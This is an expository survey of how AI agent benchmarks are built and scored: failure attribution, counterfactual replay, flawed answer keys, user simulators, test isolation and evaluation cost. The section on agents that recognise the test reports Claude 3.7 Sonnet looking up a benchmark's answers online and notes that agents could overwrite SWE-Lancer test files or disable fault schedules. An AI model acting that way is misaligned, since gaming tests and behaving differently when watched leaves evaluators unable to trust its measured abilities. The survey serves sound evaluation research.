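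Even a perfect reader might not find a single decisive error. The episode would have succeeded if the agent had searched again at step 3, asked the customer at step 4, or cancelled the booking after reading the confirmation. Calling step 3 the decisive error follows a convention of choosing the earliest chance to avoid the failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that analysts can reasonably name different steps, and collects several perspectives on each failure instead of one. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduced TraceElephant, also includes a score that accepts answers within a fixed number of steps of the label, but this doesn't help when two good answers are 20 steps apart.

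Other failures need more than one correction. If the agent has both the wrong date and the wrong destination, correcting only one still leaves a useless ticket. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles such cases with Shapley values, which average the effect of correcting a step over every possible order of making the corrections. Two errors each get half the blame if both must be corrected, but also if correcting either one would be enough, so a developer can't tell from the values alone whether she needs one repair or two.

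### Changing one step and running the episode again

A counterfactual test checks failure labels by experiment. The tester restores the environment to its state before the suspected step, changes the agent's action at that step, and lets the same agent continue. If the agent now succeeds, changing that action was enough to prevent the failure.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built the most informative successor to Who&When around this test. Small agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issued refunds, handled product recalls and recorded damaged stock. The researchers kept 62 failures that recurred when the agent tried again, with an average length of 66 steps. In October 2026, 13 models read each trajectory, and had to name one step and one replacement action. The score is

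$$\text{repair}=\text{success after the new action}-\text{success after repeating the old action}$$

with five continuations for each term. Grok 4.7 had the highest repair score, 51.3 points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, 32.3, but reached 47.4 when it could reason for longer. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. No model repaired five of the failures.

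These scores aren't comparable with the 14.2% on Who&When, because a model can earn points for any step where a repair works. In one episode, the agent paid a customer compensation for late deliveries but sent an incomplete email. The 13 models proposed these changes:

| Step | New action | Models | Success after new action | Success after old action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Send a different email | 9 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
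| 34 | Look up an order | 3 | 1 or 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 42 | Refund a different amount | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The last row also shows a weakness in the score. When the researchers repeated the old action at step 42, the agent wrote a new email at step 43 and succeeded three times out of five. When they repeated the old action at step 43, the agent had to send the faulty email again. A better email at step 43 can therefore score up to 80 points, although it may be only about 40 points better than letting the agent retry that step. Both figures are rough because they rest on five continuations. *Causal Agent Replay* avoids forcing the old action by letting the same agent choose a new one at the suspected step, which measures how much the outcome depended on that choice.

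The same problem affects the results as a whole. Canale and Soulis found that agents recovered 27.7% of the time when restarted at a random step with the old action, and write that their control removes this much from every score. In their table, it removed only 2 to 12 points from the models' scores. A control that has the agent retry the chosen step would probably lower all the scores, though it might not change their order.

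They also compared each model's repair score with how often it agreed with the other models. In 87% of the failures, GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models. This was the highest rate of any model, but Astra came eighth in repair. The result is a good reason to doubt labels based on consensus, but it is weak evidence about Astra because the repair scores are too close to rank the models.

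An episode is easier to diagnose when the model knows it failed. In a second experiment, each model watched the same episodes action by action, without knowing how they would end, and could replace one action. GPT-6.1 Sol's repair score fell from 45.2 to 30.6, while the scores of three other models didn't change significantly. Sol often used its replacement early to make the agent read a document, and the agent could still make its original mistake afterward.

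Counterfactual tests require many runs. Each diagnosis in *ReplayRCA* took ten continuations, and finding the 62 failures took 792 first attempts plus the repeats. Testing every step would take far more. Restarting a 66-step episode once from each step takes 66 + 65 + … + 1 = 2,211 steps if the continuations are as long as the original. Examining a single failure with five continuations using a new action and five using the old one at each step would therefore take about 22,000 steps, as many as 335 complete episodes. Someone also has to propose a good replacement for every step.

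The test also needs an environment that the tester can restore exactly. This is possible in a simulated shop, but an airline can't unsend an email or take back a seat that another customer has bought. The test works best for failures that recur. When Canale and Soulis tried a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, 210 attempts produced only three recurring failures, and none was stable enough to use. If an agent fails a task only some of the time, the tester needs many more continuations to tell whether a repair worked or the agent succeeded by chance.

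Replays can still be useful as training data. *AgenTracer* used replays and injected faults to label trajectories, then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on them. The model beat much larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18% on Who&When. The failures in Who&When arose naturally, so the model can't have scored well merely by spotting traces of injection.

### What the categories are good for

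A useful failure category suggests a repair. Cemri and colleagues tried two repairs on a team of programming agents. Clearer role descriptions raised the team's success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and checking the finished program against the user's goal raised it by 15.6. The gains are uncertain because they amount to only three and five tasks out of 32, but it is sensible to count the failures, repair the most common type, and test again. Retesting matters because the most common label may describe a symptom rather than a cause. For example, better checking would stop the airline agent from confirming a morning flight, but the agent would still not find the afternoon flights.

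Categories can also distinguish agents with equal success rates, given enough failures. Suppose two agents each fail 40 times, and unchecked tool results account for 50% of one agent's failures and 30% of the other's. The margin of error on that 20-point difference is about 21 points, even if every label is right. Each category's share of failures also depends on the tasks, and the shares for MAST's three categories changed from one sample to another.

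A third use is to find gaps in a test suite. If no agent ever fails to ask for clarification, the agents may be good at asking, or every task may have come with complete instructions. Listing the disturbances in a suite beside the errors agents made shows which explanation is more likely. This comparison is another reason to keep the two lists separate.

Broad categories make it easier for annotators to agree on labels but may not help developers fix the agent. For example, "inadequate verification" covers both an agent that never reads the booking confirmation, which needs an instruction to check, and one that reads it but overlooks the time, which needs a better check. Allowing only one label per failure also loses information when causes combine, so the taxonomy in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per trajectory.

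Other categories fit only the scaffolds they came from. The agent teams that MAST was based on mostly shared a workspace and one program that directed them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers teams whose agents keep separate, private records, and finds no counterpart for three MAST failure modes, including the loss of conversation history. It adds modes that MAST lacks, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed ability. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three failed forecasts by teams closer to the original ones. Even there, one failure, in which the agents drifted towards a compromise, fits no single MAST mode well.

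The airline's agent works alone, so much of MAST's second category, which covers failures between agents, doesn't apply to it. A tester could use the failure modes that do apply and add her own for shortened lists and renamed fields. She would then need two people to label the same sample separately, using only the written definitions. She would also need to calculate kappa for each mode, because a high average can hide a mode on which the two labelers barely agree.

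## How can a disturbed task stay fair?

If an airline agent fails a task in which the search tool gives a wrong price, the failure is evidence against the agent only if a competent agent could still have completed the task and the grader's answer key is right. A disturbance can violate either condition. Hiding a fact, for example, may make the task impossible, and it may also change what a good agent should do, which can make the answer key wrong.

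### A task that only looks solvable

Suppose a customer will pay at most $100 more for an afternoon flight on 14 May. One such flight costs $80 more and the other $140 more, so the answer key has the agent book the cheaper one. The tester makes the search tool report that the cheaper flight costs $180 more, and no other tool shows a price. A sensible agent will tell the customer that both flights cost too much, and the grader will record a failure.

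The agent could pass by booking the flight anyway, but nothing it reads would justify that. If the flight really did cost $180 more, the agent would read exactly the same things, and booking would be wrong. An agent that books with probability $q$ does so in both cases, so

$$P(\text{success}\mid\text{false price})+P(\text{success}\mid\text{true price})=q+(1-q)=1$$

The agent can do better when the price is false only by ignoring the customer's limit when the price is true. Here, a disturbed task counts as solvable if a competent agent can complete it using information the agent can find, not just if some sequence of tool calls would produce the right booking.

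Test designers can check solvability in four ways, and the false price can get past each of them:

| Check | How it works | Why it can miss the false price |
|---|---|---|
| Rule applied by a model | A language model decides whether the disturbed task meets a written rule | The request is complete and every tool replies |
| Equal end states | The correct final database must be the same with and without the disturbance | In both cases it shows the cheaper flight |
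| Trial runs | Agents attempt the task, and the tester keeps it if one succeeds | An agent that overlooks the price limit succeeds |
| Known solution | The tester builds the task around a solution and replays it | The booking tool still accepts the flight |

Wang and colleagues include false tool replies in AgentNoiseBench but require the noise to leave each task solvable. A model can easily apply a rule like this to thousands of tasks, but it may not check how the agent could learn the truth. A stricter rule would require the model to name another tool call that exposes the false reply.

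Requiring the same end state as in the undisturbed task works for paraphrases and renamed fields, because they don't change what the task means. It is unfair when the disturbance changes the best outcome. For example, if the booking tool stops working permanently, a good agent leaves the ticket unchanged and says so, but a grader that still uses the undisturbed task's answer key will fail it.

A careful success in a trial run is good evidence that a task is solvable, but a few failures are only weak evidence that it is unsolvable, as with the outcome-critical labels in LHAW. Discarding every task that no agent solves can therefore remove hard but fair tasks, and those that remain may be too easy for agents better than the ones in the trial.

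A known solution is most useful in a generated world, because the tester can also write a solver limited to the agent's tools and observations. A generated world can still be unfair, since even a perfect player could lose on some maps in Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's grid game. Generated tasks may also be too easy. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026), the same agent passed 42% of hand-written retail tasks from tau2-bench and 86% of generated ones.

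The restricted solver would catch the false price because it would have no way to justify the booking. The tester could then repair the task by adding a fare-quote tool that returns the true price. An agent that still failed would have missed a check it could have made.

### When the answer key is wrong

Even an undisturbed task is unfair if its answer key is wrong. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced the airline tasks used in several of the tests above. Its airline policy has special rules for payment methods, checked bags, changes and cancellations, and an answer key can easily contradict one of them.

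In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every airline and retail task and found many such errors. In one airline task, the answer key includes sending a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking, and the customer wants neither. In a retail task, the key includes exchanging an item for an identical one, which the policy forbids. The instructions for 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks also lacked detail. For example, one customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and only one matches the key.

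Citing this review, Rabanser and colleagues exclude 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the remaining 26 lists the reasons, which include wrong passenger details, ambiguous requests and past dates that make the requested action impossible.

Wrong answer keys distort measures of confidence as well as success. Suppose an agent handles 90% of tasks correctly and always states 90% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated. If one key in five is wrong and the agent fails all of those tasks, its measured success rate is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. It appears overconfident by 18 points, and one minus its Brier score falls from 0.91 to about 0.77, although the agent hasn't changed.

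Suspect tasks make the score on Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page hard to interpret. Across all 50 airline tasks, the model succeeded 51.6% of the time and had a calibration score of 0.676, which means an average gap of about 32 points between confidence and success. If the model was overconfident throughout, its confidence averaged about 84%. Because 24 of the tasks are suspect, that gap may come largely from the tests.

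When Rabanser and colleagues removed the flawed tasks, success rates rose for all agents, and predictability and safety improved for almost all, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. The formulas for these scores may explain this. A good agent fails a task with a wrong answer key every time, which counts as perfect consistency, so removing the task can lower the agent's consistency score. The retention ratio may not change. If an agent succeeds on 80% of sound tasks in the clean condition and 60% when disturbed, adding an equal number of tasks that it always fails halves both rates and leaves the ratio at 0.75. But the difference between the rates shrinks from 20 points to 10, so the disturbance looks less harmful by that measure.

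Cuadron and colleagues corrected the tasks instead of removing them. These are the airline success rates, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 went from last place to first after the corrections. The original differences between the models were within the margin of error, but GPT-5's corrected lead of 20 points over Qwen3 is too large to be chance, so the errors had apparently hidden a real difference. Not all of the increase comes from better keys, because Cuadron and colleagues also added detail to the customers' instructions.

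Reviewers don't fully agree on which tasks are flawed. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reports that GPT-4o with the ReAct scaffold succeeded 39.6% of the time on all 50 airline tasks, 49.4% after removing tasks with wrong answer keys, and 52.3% after also removing those with faulty user instructions. The last two percentages fit 34 and 31 remaining tasks, so that review removed 19 tasks, not 24. The results also imply that GPT-4o passed 15 of its 80 attempts at tasks with wrong answer keys. It may have passed some of them by making the same mistake as the key.

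According to Cuadron and colleagues, the same errors persist in the airline and retail tasks of tau2-bench. If the 12 airline tasks that AgentNoiseBench seems to have used are a typical sample, about six of them are flawed.

Even with a correct answer key, grading can be harsh on agents that recover from mistakes. Cuadron and colleagues found that each extra or missing database-changing action cut Claude Sonnet 4's odds of success on airline tasks by 96%, compared with 19% for each extra or missing lookup. Their conclusion that agents need safeguards before such changes is sensible, but the grader compares final databases, so an extra lookup doesn't affect the result and an extra change usually counts against the agent. As in Gaia2, an agent may therefore fail even after correcting a wrong booking.

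### Ten benchmarks against a checklist

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) drew on problems like these to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It separates task validity from outcome validity. Task validity means an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. Outcome validity means the grader records a success if and only if the agent completed the task. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

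Failing an item on the checklist doesn't show how far the scores are off, so the measured effects are more informative:

| Benchmark | Problem | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| tau-bench, airline | Doing nothing passes the deliberately impossible tasks | An agent that returns nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | Scores are about 31 points too high |
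| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score is 28 points too low |

The agent that returned nothing beat one based on GPT-4o. Rewarding inaction is an especially serious flaw in tests with disturbances. Suppose an airline agent succeeds in 60% of clean episodes, and the tester then disables every tool. The agent still passes the 38% of tasks whose correct outcome is an unchanged database. Its retention ratio is therefore 0.63 (38/60), although it can no longer help anyone. A tester can expose the problem by running a do-nothing agent with and without the disturbance, or by also requiring the agent to explain why it refused.

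A language model could grade those explanations, but its judgements need checking too. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, a model and a program graded the same 99 retail transcripts and agreed on 74% of them. Their kappa was only 0.09, because they would have agreed on about 71% by chance.

The checklist also recommends an automatic solver and a close look at surprising results in pilot runs. If agents fail easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, they may be using a shortcut. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, and noticed that agents kept passing one kind of attack. The agents could directly reach a server that they were supposed to reach only through the application under attack. Fixing this flaw and a check that counted attacks that had never run reduced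 the overestimate by 33 points.

### Customers who are too helpful

The user simulator can spoil a task even when the answer key is correct. *UserProxyBench* (2026) warns that simulators leak information, invent facts or stop early. For example, if the tester removes the travel date from the customer's request but leaves it in the simulator's brief, the simulator may volunteer it in the first message, and the agent then faces the undisturbed task. If the simulator invents a date, the agent may use it and fail. *UserProxyBench* scores simulators on how well they keep to their role in the test, which doesn't show whether they behave like people.

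*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tau-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The highest of 31 results is probably partly due to luck, but the agent also succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people.

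The conversations suggest a reason. GPT-4o, one of the simulators, differed from people in these ways:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to give names, order numbers and other details at once, while people waited until the agent asked. GPT-4o hedged even when its brief was clear, which added noise that no tester had chosen, even in the clean condition. Another simulator, UserLM-8b, sometimes broke character and introduced itself as a customer service agent. It is one of four models trained to imitate users or human behaviour, and the agent did worse with all four than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complex briefs.

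The people in the study were playing roles too, and a real traveller knows her own plans better than a participant who has just read them. The participants also disagreed with the grader, judging 70.6% of its failed episodes successful and 33% of its passed episodes unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the grader misses much of what matters to users. Wrong answer keys may account for some of the disagreement, since the study used the original tasks. Customers can also misjudge an episode, for example by approving of a refund that the policy forbids.

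*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on retail tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. With simulated users, agents' scores were too low on hard tasks and too high on moderately difficult ones, so no single adjustment would correct all the scores. Simulated users were also a poorer substitute for some groups, especially speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

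Using the same simulator with and without a disturbance removes part of the bias from the comparison. This doesn't help if the simulator undoes the disturbance by supplying a date that was meant to be missing, so testers should count how many conversations contained the intended gap. Instructing a simulator to be more realistic may not work. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 mini on 50 tasks, and its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend running most comparisons with simulators, then repeating a smaller set with people to see whether the ranking of agents holds.

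### Do the disturbances resemble real ones?

A solvable task with a sound grader can still measure an agent's performance poorly if its disturbances are unrealistic. AgentNoiseBench bases its types of noise on logs, but its designers tuned the noise to lower agents' performance. Rabanser and colleagues list how to choose realistic and informative disturbances as an open question.

How often each disturbance occurs can decide which agent is better. Here are invented success rates for two airline agents:

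| | Clean | Shortened flight list | Missing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Agent B | 78% | 75% | 50% |

In a test with equal numbers of the two disturbances, B succeeds in 62.5% of episodes and A in 50%. Suppose that at the real airline, the list is too short in 3% of episodes, the date is missing in 20%, and the two never coincide. A then succeeds in 0.77 × 80 + 0.03 × 40 + 0.20 × 60, or 74.8% of episodes, and B in 72.3%. If a test reports a separate result for each disturbance, an airline can weight the results by its own frequencies, which it can't do with only an average over the test's mix.

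Even if artificial faults occur as often as natural ones, they may not affect an agent in the same way. To find out, researchers would have to score a group of agents under disturbance, put them to work, and record how often they fail. The disturbed scores would need to predict those failures better than clean scores alone, because a more capable agent will usually do better in both the disturbed test and real use. This would take many agents, since with 15, the number that Rabanser and colleagues tested, even a simple correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to be distinguishable from chance. Zhou and colleagues ran a partial version of this check, in which a person replaced the simulated customer but the airline was still simulated.

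### Agents that recognise the test

An agent that knows it is being tested may behave differently than it would at work, and it may look for the answers. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce results by running code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead found the answer in the benchmark's dataset online, and acknowledged that the dataset was for benchmarking AI agents.

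Disturbances can reveal that an episode is a test. If customers change their minds in every episode, or tools fail far more often than they do in practice, an agent may learn to expect problems. It might then double-check every flight list during the test but not in real use. Including undisturbed episodes and varying the kind and timing of faults makes the pattern harder to recognise. Rabanser and colleagues recommend tests that generate new variations of each task, which would also make answers harder to look up.

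Answers can also reach an agent through its scaffold. In December 2025, Princeton HAL removed one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because worked examples in the agent's scaffold included tasks from the test.

Zhu and colleagues' checklist calls for an environment that keeps the answers out of the agent's reach, starts each task without leftovers from the last, and stays fixed after release. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could list and overwrite the files without the password. In a test with disturbances, an agent with access to the file system might also find the schedule of faults or switch the faults off. Leftovers can create unintended disturbances too, such as when a seat booked in one episode is missing from the next.

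In 2026, agents in several evaluations reached the systems of real organisations, so isolation must also protect people outside the test. Cutting off the internet entirely would rule out tests of web research, but an agent can search a stored copy of the relevant pages without touching live sites. A stored copy would also have protected OSWorld's tasks from the website changes that broke them. The tester would then have to add any changes to the pages deliberately, and could check that the agent can still finish the task after each one.

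## How far can such tests be scaled up?

Suppose a tester has 100 sound airline tasks and runs each one five times under each of four disturbances, one disturbance at a time, at three strengths. That takes 100 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 6,000 episodes, plus 500 in the clean condition. If the tester also combines disturbances, and each can be absent or present at any of three strengths, there are 4⁴ = 256 combinations, which take 128,000 episodes.

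At an illustrative $0.44 per episode, the 6,500 episodes cost $2,860 for each agent, and the 128,000 cost about $56,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports this figure as the median cost per task on tau-bench's airline tasks. The most expensive agent cost $3.61 per task, which would raise the totals to about $23,000 and $462,000.

Other kinds of work cost more. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, collected these costs of one pass through three test sets from a public leaderboard in June 2026:

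| Model | GAIA (165 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | SWE-bench Multimodal (517 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $122 | $760 | $1,453 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $297 | $935 | $641 |
| Claude 5 | $1,305 | $715 | $2,270 |

On GAIA, an episode cost $0.74 with GPT-5.5 and $7.91 with the Claude model, so 6,500 similar episodes would cost between $4,800 and $51,000. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard at about $40,000 for 21,730 episodes, with one run per task. Running each task eight times, still without disturbances, would cost about $320,000.

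Disturbed episodes probably cost more than clean ones, because agents repeat calls and ask questions. An agent usually rereads its whole record at every step. If each step adds $m$ tokens, $n$ steps require it to read

$$m(1+2+\dots+n)=\frac{m\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. Going from 10 steps to 20 raises this from 55$m$ to 210$m$, almost four times as much. Discounts for text that a provider has recently processed soften the effect on the bill. *Proof of Time* (2026), a test of scientific judgement, found that token use often grew faster than the number of messages allowed.

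Capping the length of each episode could save money, but *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, shows that such caps change how capable agents appear. They could also exaggerate the effect of a disturbance. For example, an agent that needs 20 steps in the clean condition and 35 when a tool is broken will fail under a 30-step cap, even though it can work around the broken tool.

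### More tasks or more runs?

With 50 independent episodes in each condition, a fall from 80% to 70% has a 95% margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{50}+\frac{0.7\times0.3}{50}}\approx 17\text{ points}$$

so the tester can't distinguish it from no fall at all. The grid game had samples of this size. About 142 episodes per condition would shrink the margin to 10 points, but this is still too few to plan on. Even if the true fall is 10 points, the measured fall will come out below 10 about half the time. To detect the fall in 80% of such experiments, the tester needs about 290 episodes per condition.

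Running the same tasks in both conditions reduces this number. Some tasks are easy with or without the disturbance and others are hard either way, and neither kind says much about its effect. Suppose the tester runs each task once in each condition, with these invented results:

| | Succeeds when disturbed | Fails when disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds when clean | 66% | 14% |
| Fails when clean | 4% | 16% |

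The success rates are again 80% and 70%. With $b$ for the share of tasks lost to the disturbance (14%) and $c$ for the share gained (4%), the fall is $b-c$ and its margin of error over $n$ tasks is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

For 50 tasks this gives 11 points instead of 17. Detecting the fall in 80% of experiments takes about 133 tasks, down from about 290. Pairing requires no extra episodes, but the tester has to publish or keep each task's result, because the two success rates alone don't determine $b$ and $c$.

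Fifty tasks are still too few. They would yield about seven losses and two gains, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time even if the disturbance had no effect.

Running each task more often helps less than it seems to, because rerunning tasks that a model always or never solves gives almost no new information. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, runs each of its software tasks six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks near the difficulty where GPT-5 succeeds half the time, the model always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

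If the mixed tasks each have a 50% chance of success, the margins of error on the overall success rate are:

| Design | Episodes | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, one run each | 50 | 13.9 points |
| 50 tasks, six runs each | 300 | 11.8 points |
| 50 tasks, unlimited runs | – | 11.3 points |
| 300 tasks, one run each | 300 | 5.7 points |

These margins apply to a tester who wants to predict how the agent would do on similar tasks. An airline that cares only about these 50 tasks can learn what it needs from repeated runs, and estimating pass^k requires them. Repeats also help more when measuring the effect of a disturbance on paired tasks, because pairing already removes much of the difference between easy and hard tasks. But a tester who can run 500 episodes per condition and wants only the average loss should prefer 500 tasks run once to 100 tasks run five times.

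### Leaving out part of the grid

Gupta's ReliabilityBench tested every combination of its settings, which limited it to 20 tasks. A tester can learn most of what a full grid would show from fewer combinations. With four disturbances (noise, missing information, goal shift and drift), each either on or off, the full grid has 16 combinations. A tester could run only the eight that have an even number of disturbances on: the clean condition, the six pairs, and all four together. Each disturbance is on in four of these eight and off in the other four.

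With 500 episodes per combination, this half-grid design takes 4,000 episodes and estimates the effect of noise by comparing 2,000 noisy episodes with 2,000 noiseless ones. Testing the disturbances one at a time would split the same 4,000 episodes across five conditions, so each comparison would be between 800 episodes and another 800. If all episodes are independent, the half-grid's margin of error is about 37% smaller.

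A test that runs only some combinations of disturbances measures the average effect of noise across episodes that often include other disturbances, not the effect of adding noise to a clean task. It also can't separate some interactions. For example, the results look the same whether noise and missing information make each other worse or goal shifts and drift do. If such an effect appears, the tester can run some of the omitted combinations to find out which pair caused it.

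Testing rare disturbances with fewer episodes requires a different method. If the airline's search tool shortens its list in 3% of episodes, 1,000 ordinary episodes contain only about 30 shortened lists. Pan and colleagues recommend borrowing accelerated testing from engineering, which makes harmful conditions more frequent or more severe than in normal use. The tester can run a set of episodes that all have shortened lists, then weight their result by the 3% rate.

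Leaving out tasks is riskier. Ndzomga proposes keeping only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, since tasks that nearly everyone passes or fails do little to distinguish agents. On the benchmarks with enough such tasks, this cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% while largely preserving the ranking of agents. Hugging Face notes that tests of single answers can often shrink a hundredfold. But predictions of the agents' absolute scores became much worse when the scaffold changed, and retention ratios are calculated from absolute scores. A disturbance may also lower scores more on tasks of medium difficulty than on the easy tasks that make up much of an airline's work.

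Shi and colleagues instead stop an episode as soon as its outcome looks certain. Two small classifiers, trained on other agents' records from the same test, detect signs of success and failure. Their predictions were correct 89% to 97% of the time, and stopping early saved 13% to 26% of steps while shifting each agent's success rate by only one or two percentage points on average. One sign of failure is an agent repeating an edit while the error stays the same. An agent waiting out a temporary tool fault looks much like this shortly before it recovers. A classifier trained on clean episodes could therefore record recoveries as failures, so it would need retraining on disturbed episodes.

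### AgentCE-Bench

Writing hundreds of tasks by hand is slow, but a program can generate them. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCE-Bench*, generate planning puzzles in six subjects, such as meals, travel and computer parts. In the April 2026 test's course-scheduling puzzles, the agent completes a timetable of five days with seven periods each. The generator first fills all 35 places with a valid solution and derives rules from it. It then empties some places, called hidden slots, and offers 25 candidates for each:

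| Candidate | Rules for the slot | Rules for the whole timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Correct course | Meets them | Meets them |
| Filtered course | Breaks at least one | Irrelevant |
| Decoy | Meets them | Breaks at least one |

For example, one slot needs a course with a difficulty of at most 4 and a price of at most 460. The correct course is "Analysis 191", priced at 379. Seven decoys also meet both limits but break a rule for the whole timetable, such as the cap of 10,895 on its total price. The agent can filter courses by one attribute at a time. It can also check whether a slot or the whole timetable is valid, but the result is only a yes or no.

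The generator accepts a decoy only if it makes the timetable invalid whatever the agent chose in earlier decoy slots, assuming the agent fills the later slots correctly. This guarantees a single solution, because in any timetable that contains decoys, the slots after the last decoy are filled correctly, so that decoy makes the timetable invalid. The known solution also satisfies one of the solvability checks described earlier.

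The number of hidden slots controls a task's length, and the number of decoys controls its difficulty. Without decoys, the number of steps grew roughly in line with the number of slots. With 15 hidden slots, scores fell as decoys were added. But adding slots can also lower the success rate. For example, an agent that fills each slot correctly 95% of the time and never corrects a mistake would complete 95% of tasks with one slot and 34% of tasks with 21.

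Yang and colleagues tested 13 open models on 324 tasks, with one task in each subject for every combination of six lengths and nine decoy settings. Qwen3.5-397B completed 84.9% of the tasks, Qwen3.5-27B 74.7% and Qwen3.5-4B 36.1%. The published settings contain at least one mistake, since a task with one hidden slot and 25 decoys would need 26 candidates for that slot.

They then made tool calls fail at random with a probability of 0.1 or 0.3. They report that performance dropped noticeably at 0.1 and further at 0.3, especially on tasks with more slots and decoys. The evidence is thin because they tested only one model, Qwen3.5-122B, on course scheduling alone, and published the results as coloured grids without average scores. Each cell in a grid covers a single task, which is too few to show how sensitive that combination of settings is to failures. When no tool calls were made to fail,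 the model completed 44 of the 54 tasks (81%). A drop from there to 70% would have a margin of error of about 16 points, or less if the analysis compared results task by task.

The reported drop is also hard to interpret. This model took an average of 156 steps per task across all subjects. If each step is one call, repeating every failed call until it works would take about 173 steps at the lower failure rate and 223 at the higher one, well within the 600-step limit. Either the agent didn't retry enough, or something prevented retries from working. The cause may be that each task allows only a limited number of candidate searches and whole-timetable checks. Yang and colleagues don't say whether a failed call counts towards these limits. If it does, the failures also reduced the information the agent could get.

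Cost doesn't explain the small sample. All tool results come from stored files, so the test doesn't have to run a website or simulate a customer. The 324 tasks took this model 3.8 hours on eight H200 processors. At $2.50 per processor-hour, the price Hugging Face assumes for the older H100, that comes to $76, or 23 cents per task. Repeating the failure test at both rates in all six subjects would have cost perhaps $150 to $200.

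Stored files save less time on other tests. Yang and colleagues found that the environment, including the simulated customer, took up 41% of the running time in tau2-bench. Removing the whole environment would make the test at most 1.7 times as fast, because the agent's model would still have to run. It would also remove the simulated customer, who can withhold a date or change her mind.

### The shortage of long tasks

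A generator can make a puzzle longer, but nobody knows how long a person would need for it. METR measures task length by human working time. It fits a curve to each model's results, in which the chance of success falls as the human time $t$ rises:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. To estimate $h$, the suite needs tasks both shorter and longer than $h$.

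METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But only 5 of the 228 tasks run 16 hours or longer, as The Decoder reported in May 2026, and METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Running each of those five tasks six times does not widen the range of tasks tested.

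Measuring how long people take to finish tasks is slow and expensive. METR hires professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. At a hypothetical wage of $100 an hour, three people who each finish a 16-hour task would cost $4,800, and 100 such tasks would cost $480,000, plus the cost of failed attempts.

The human completion times are also uncertain. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, a blog post about METR's original study, people ran out of time after eight hours. If a task typically takes ten hours, only the fastest people finish within that limit, so the average of successful times is too low. METR also expects an error in the other direction, because its contractors know less about each project than someone who works on it every day.

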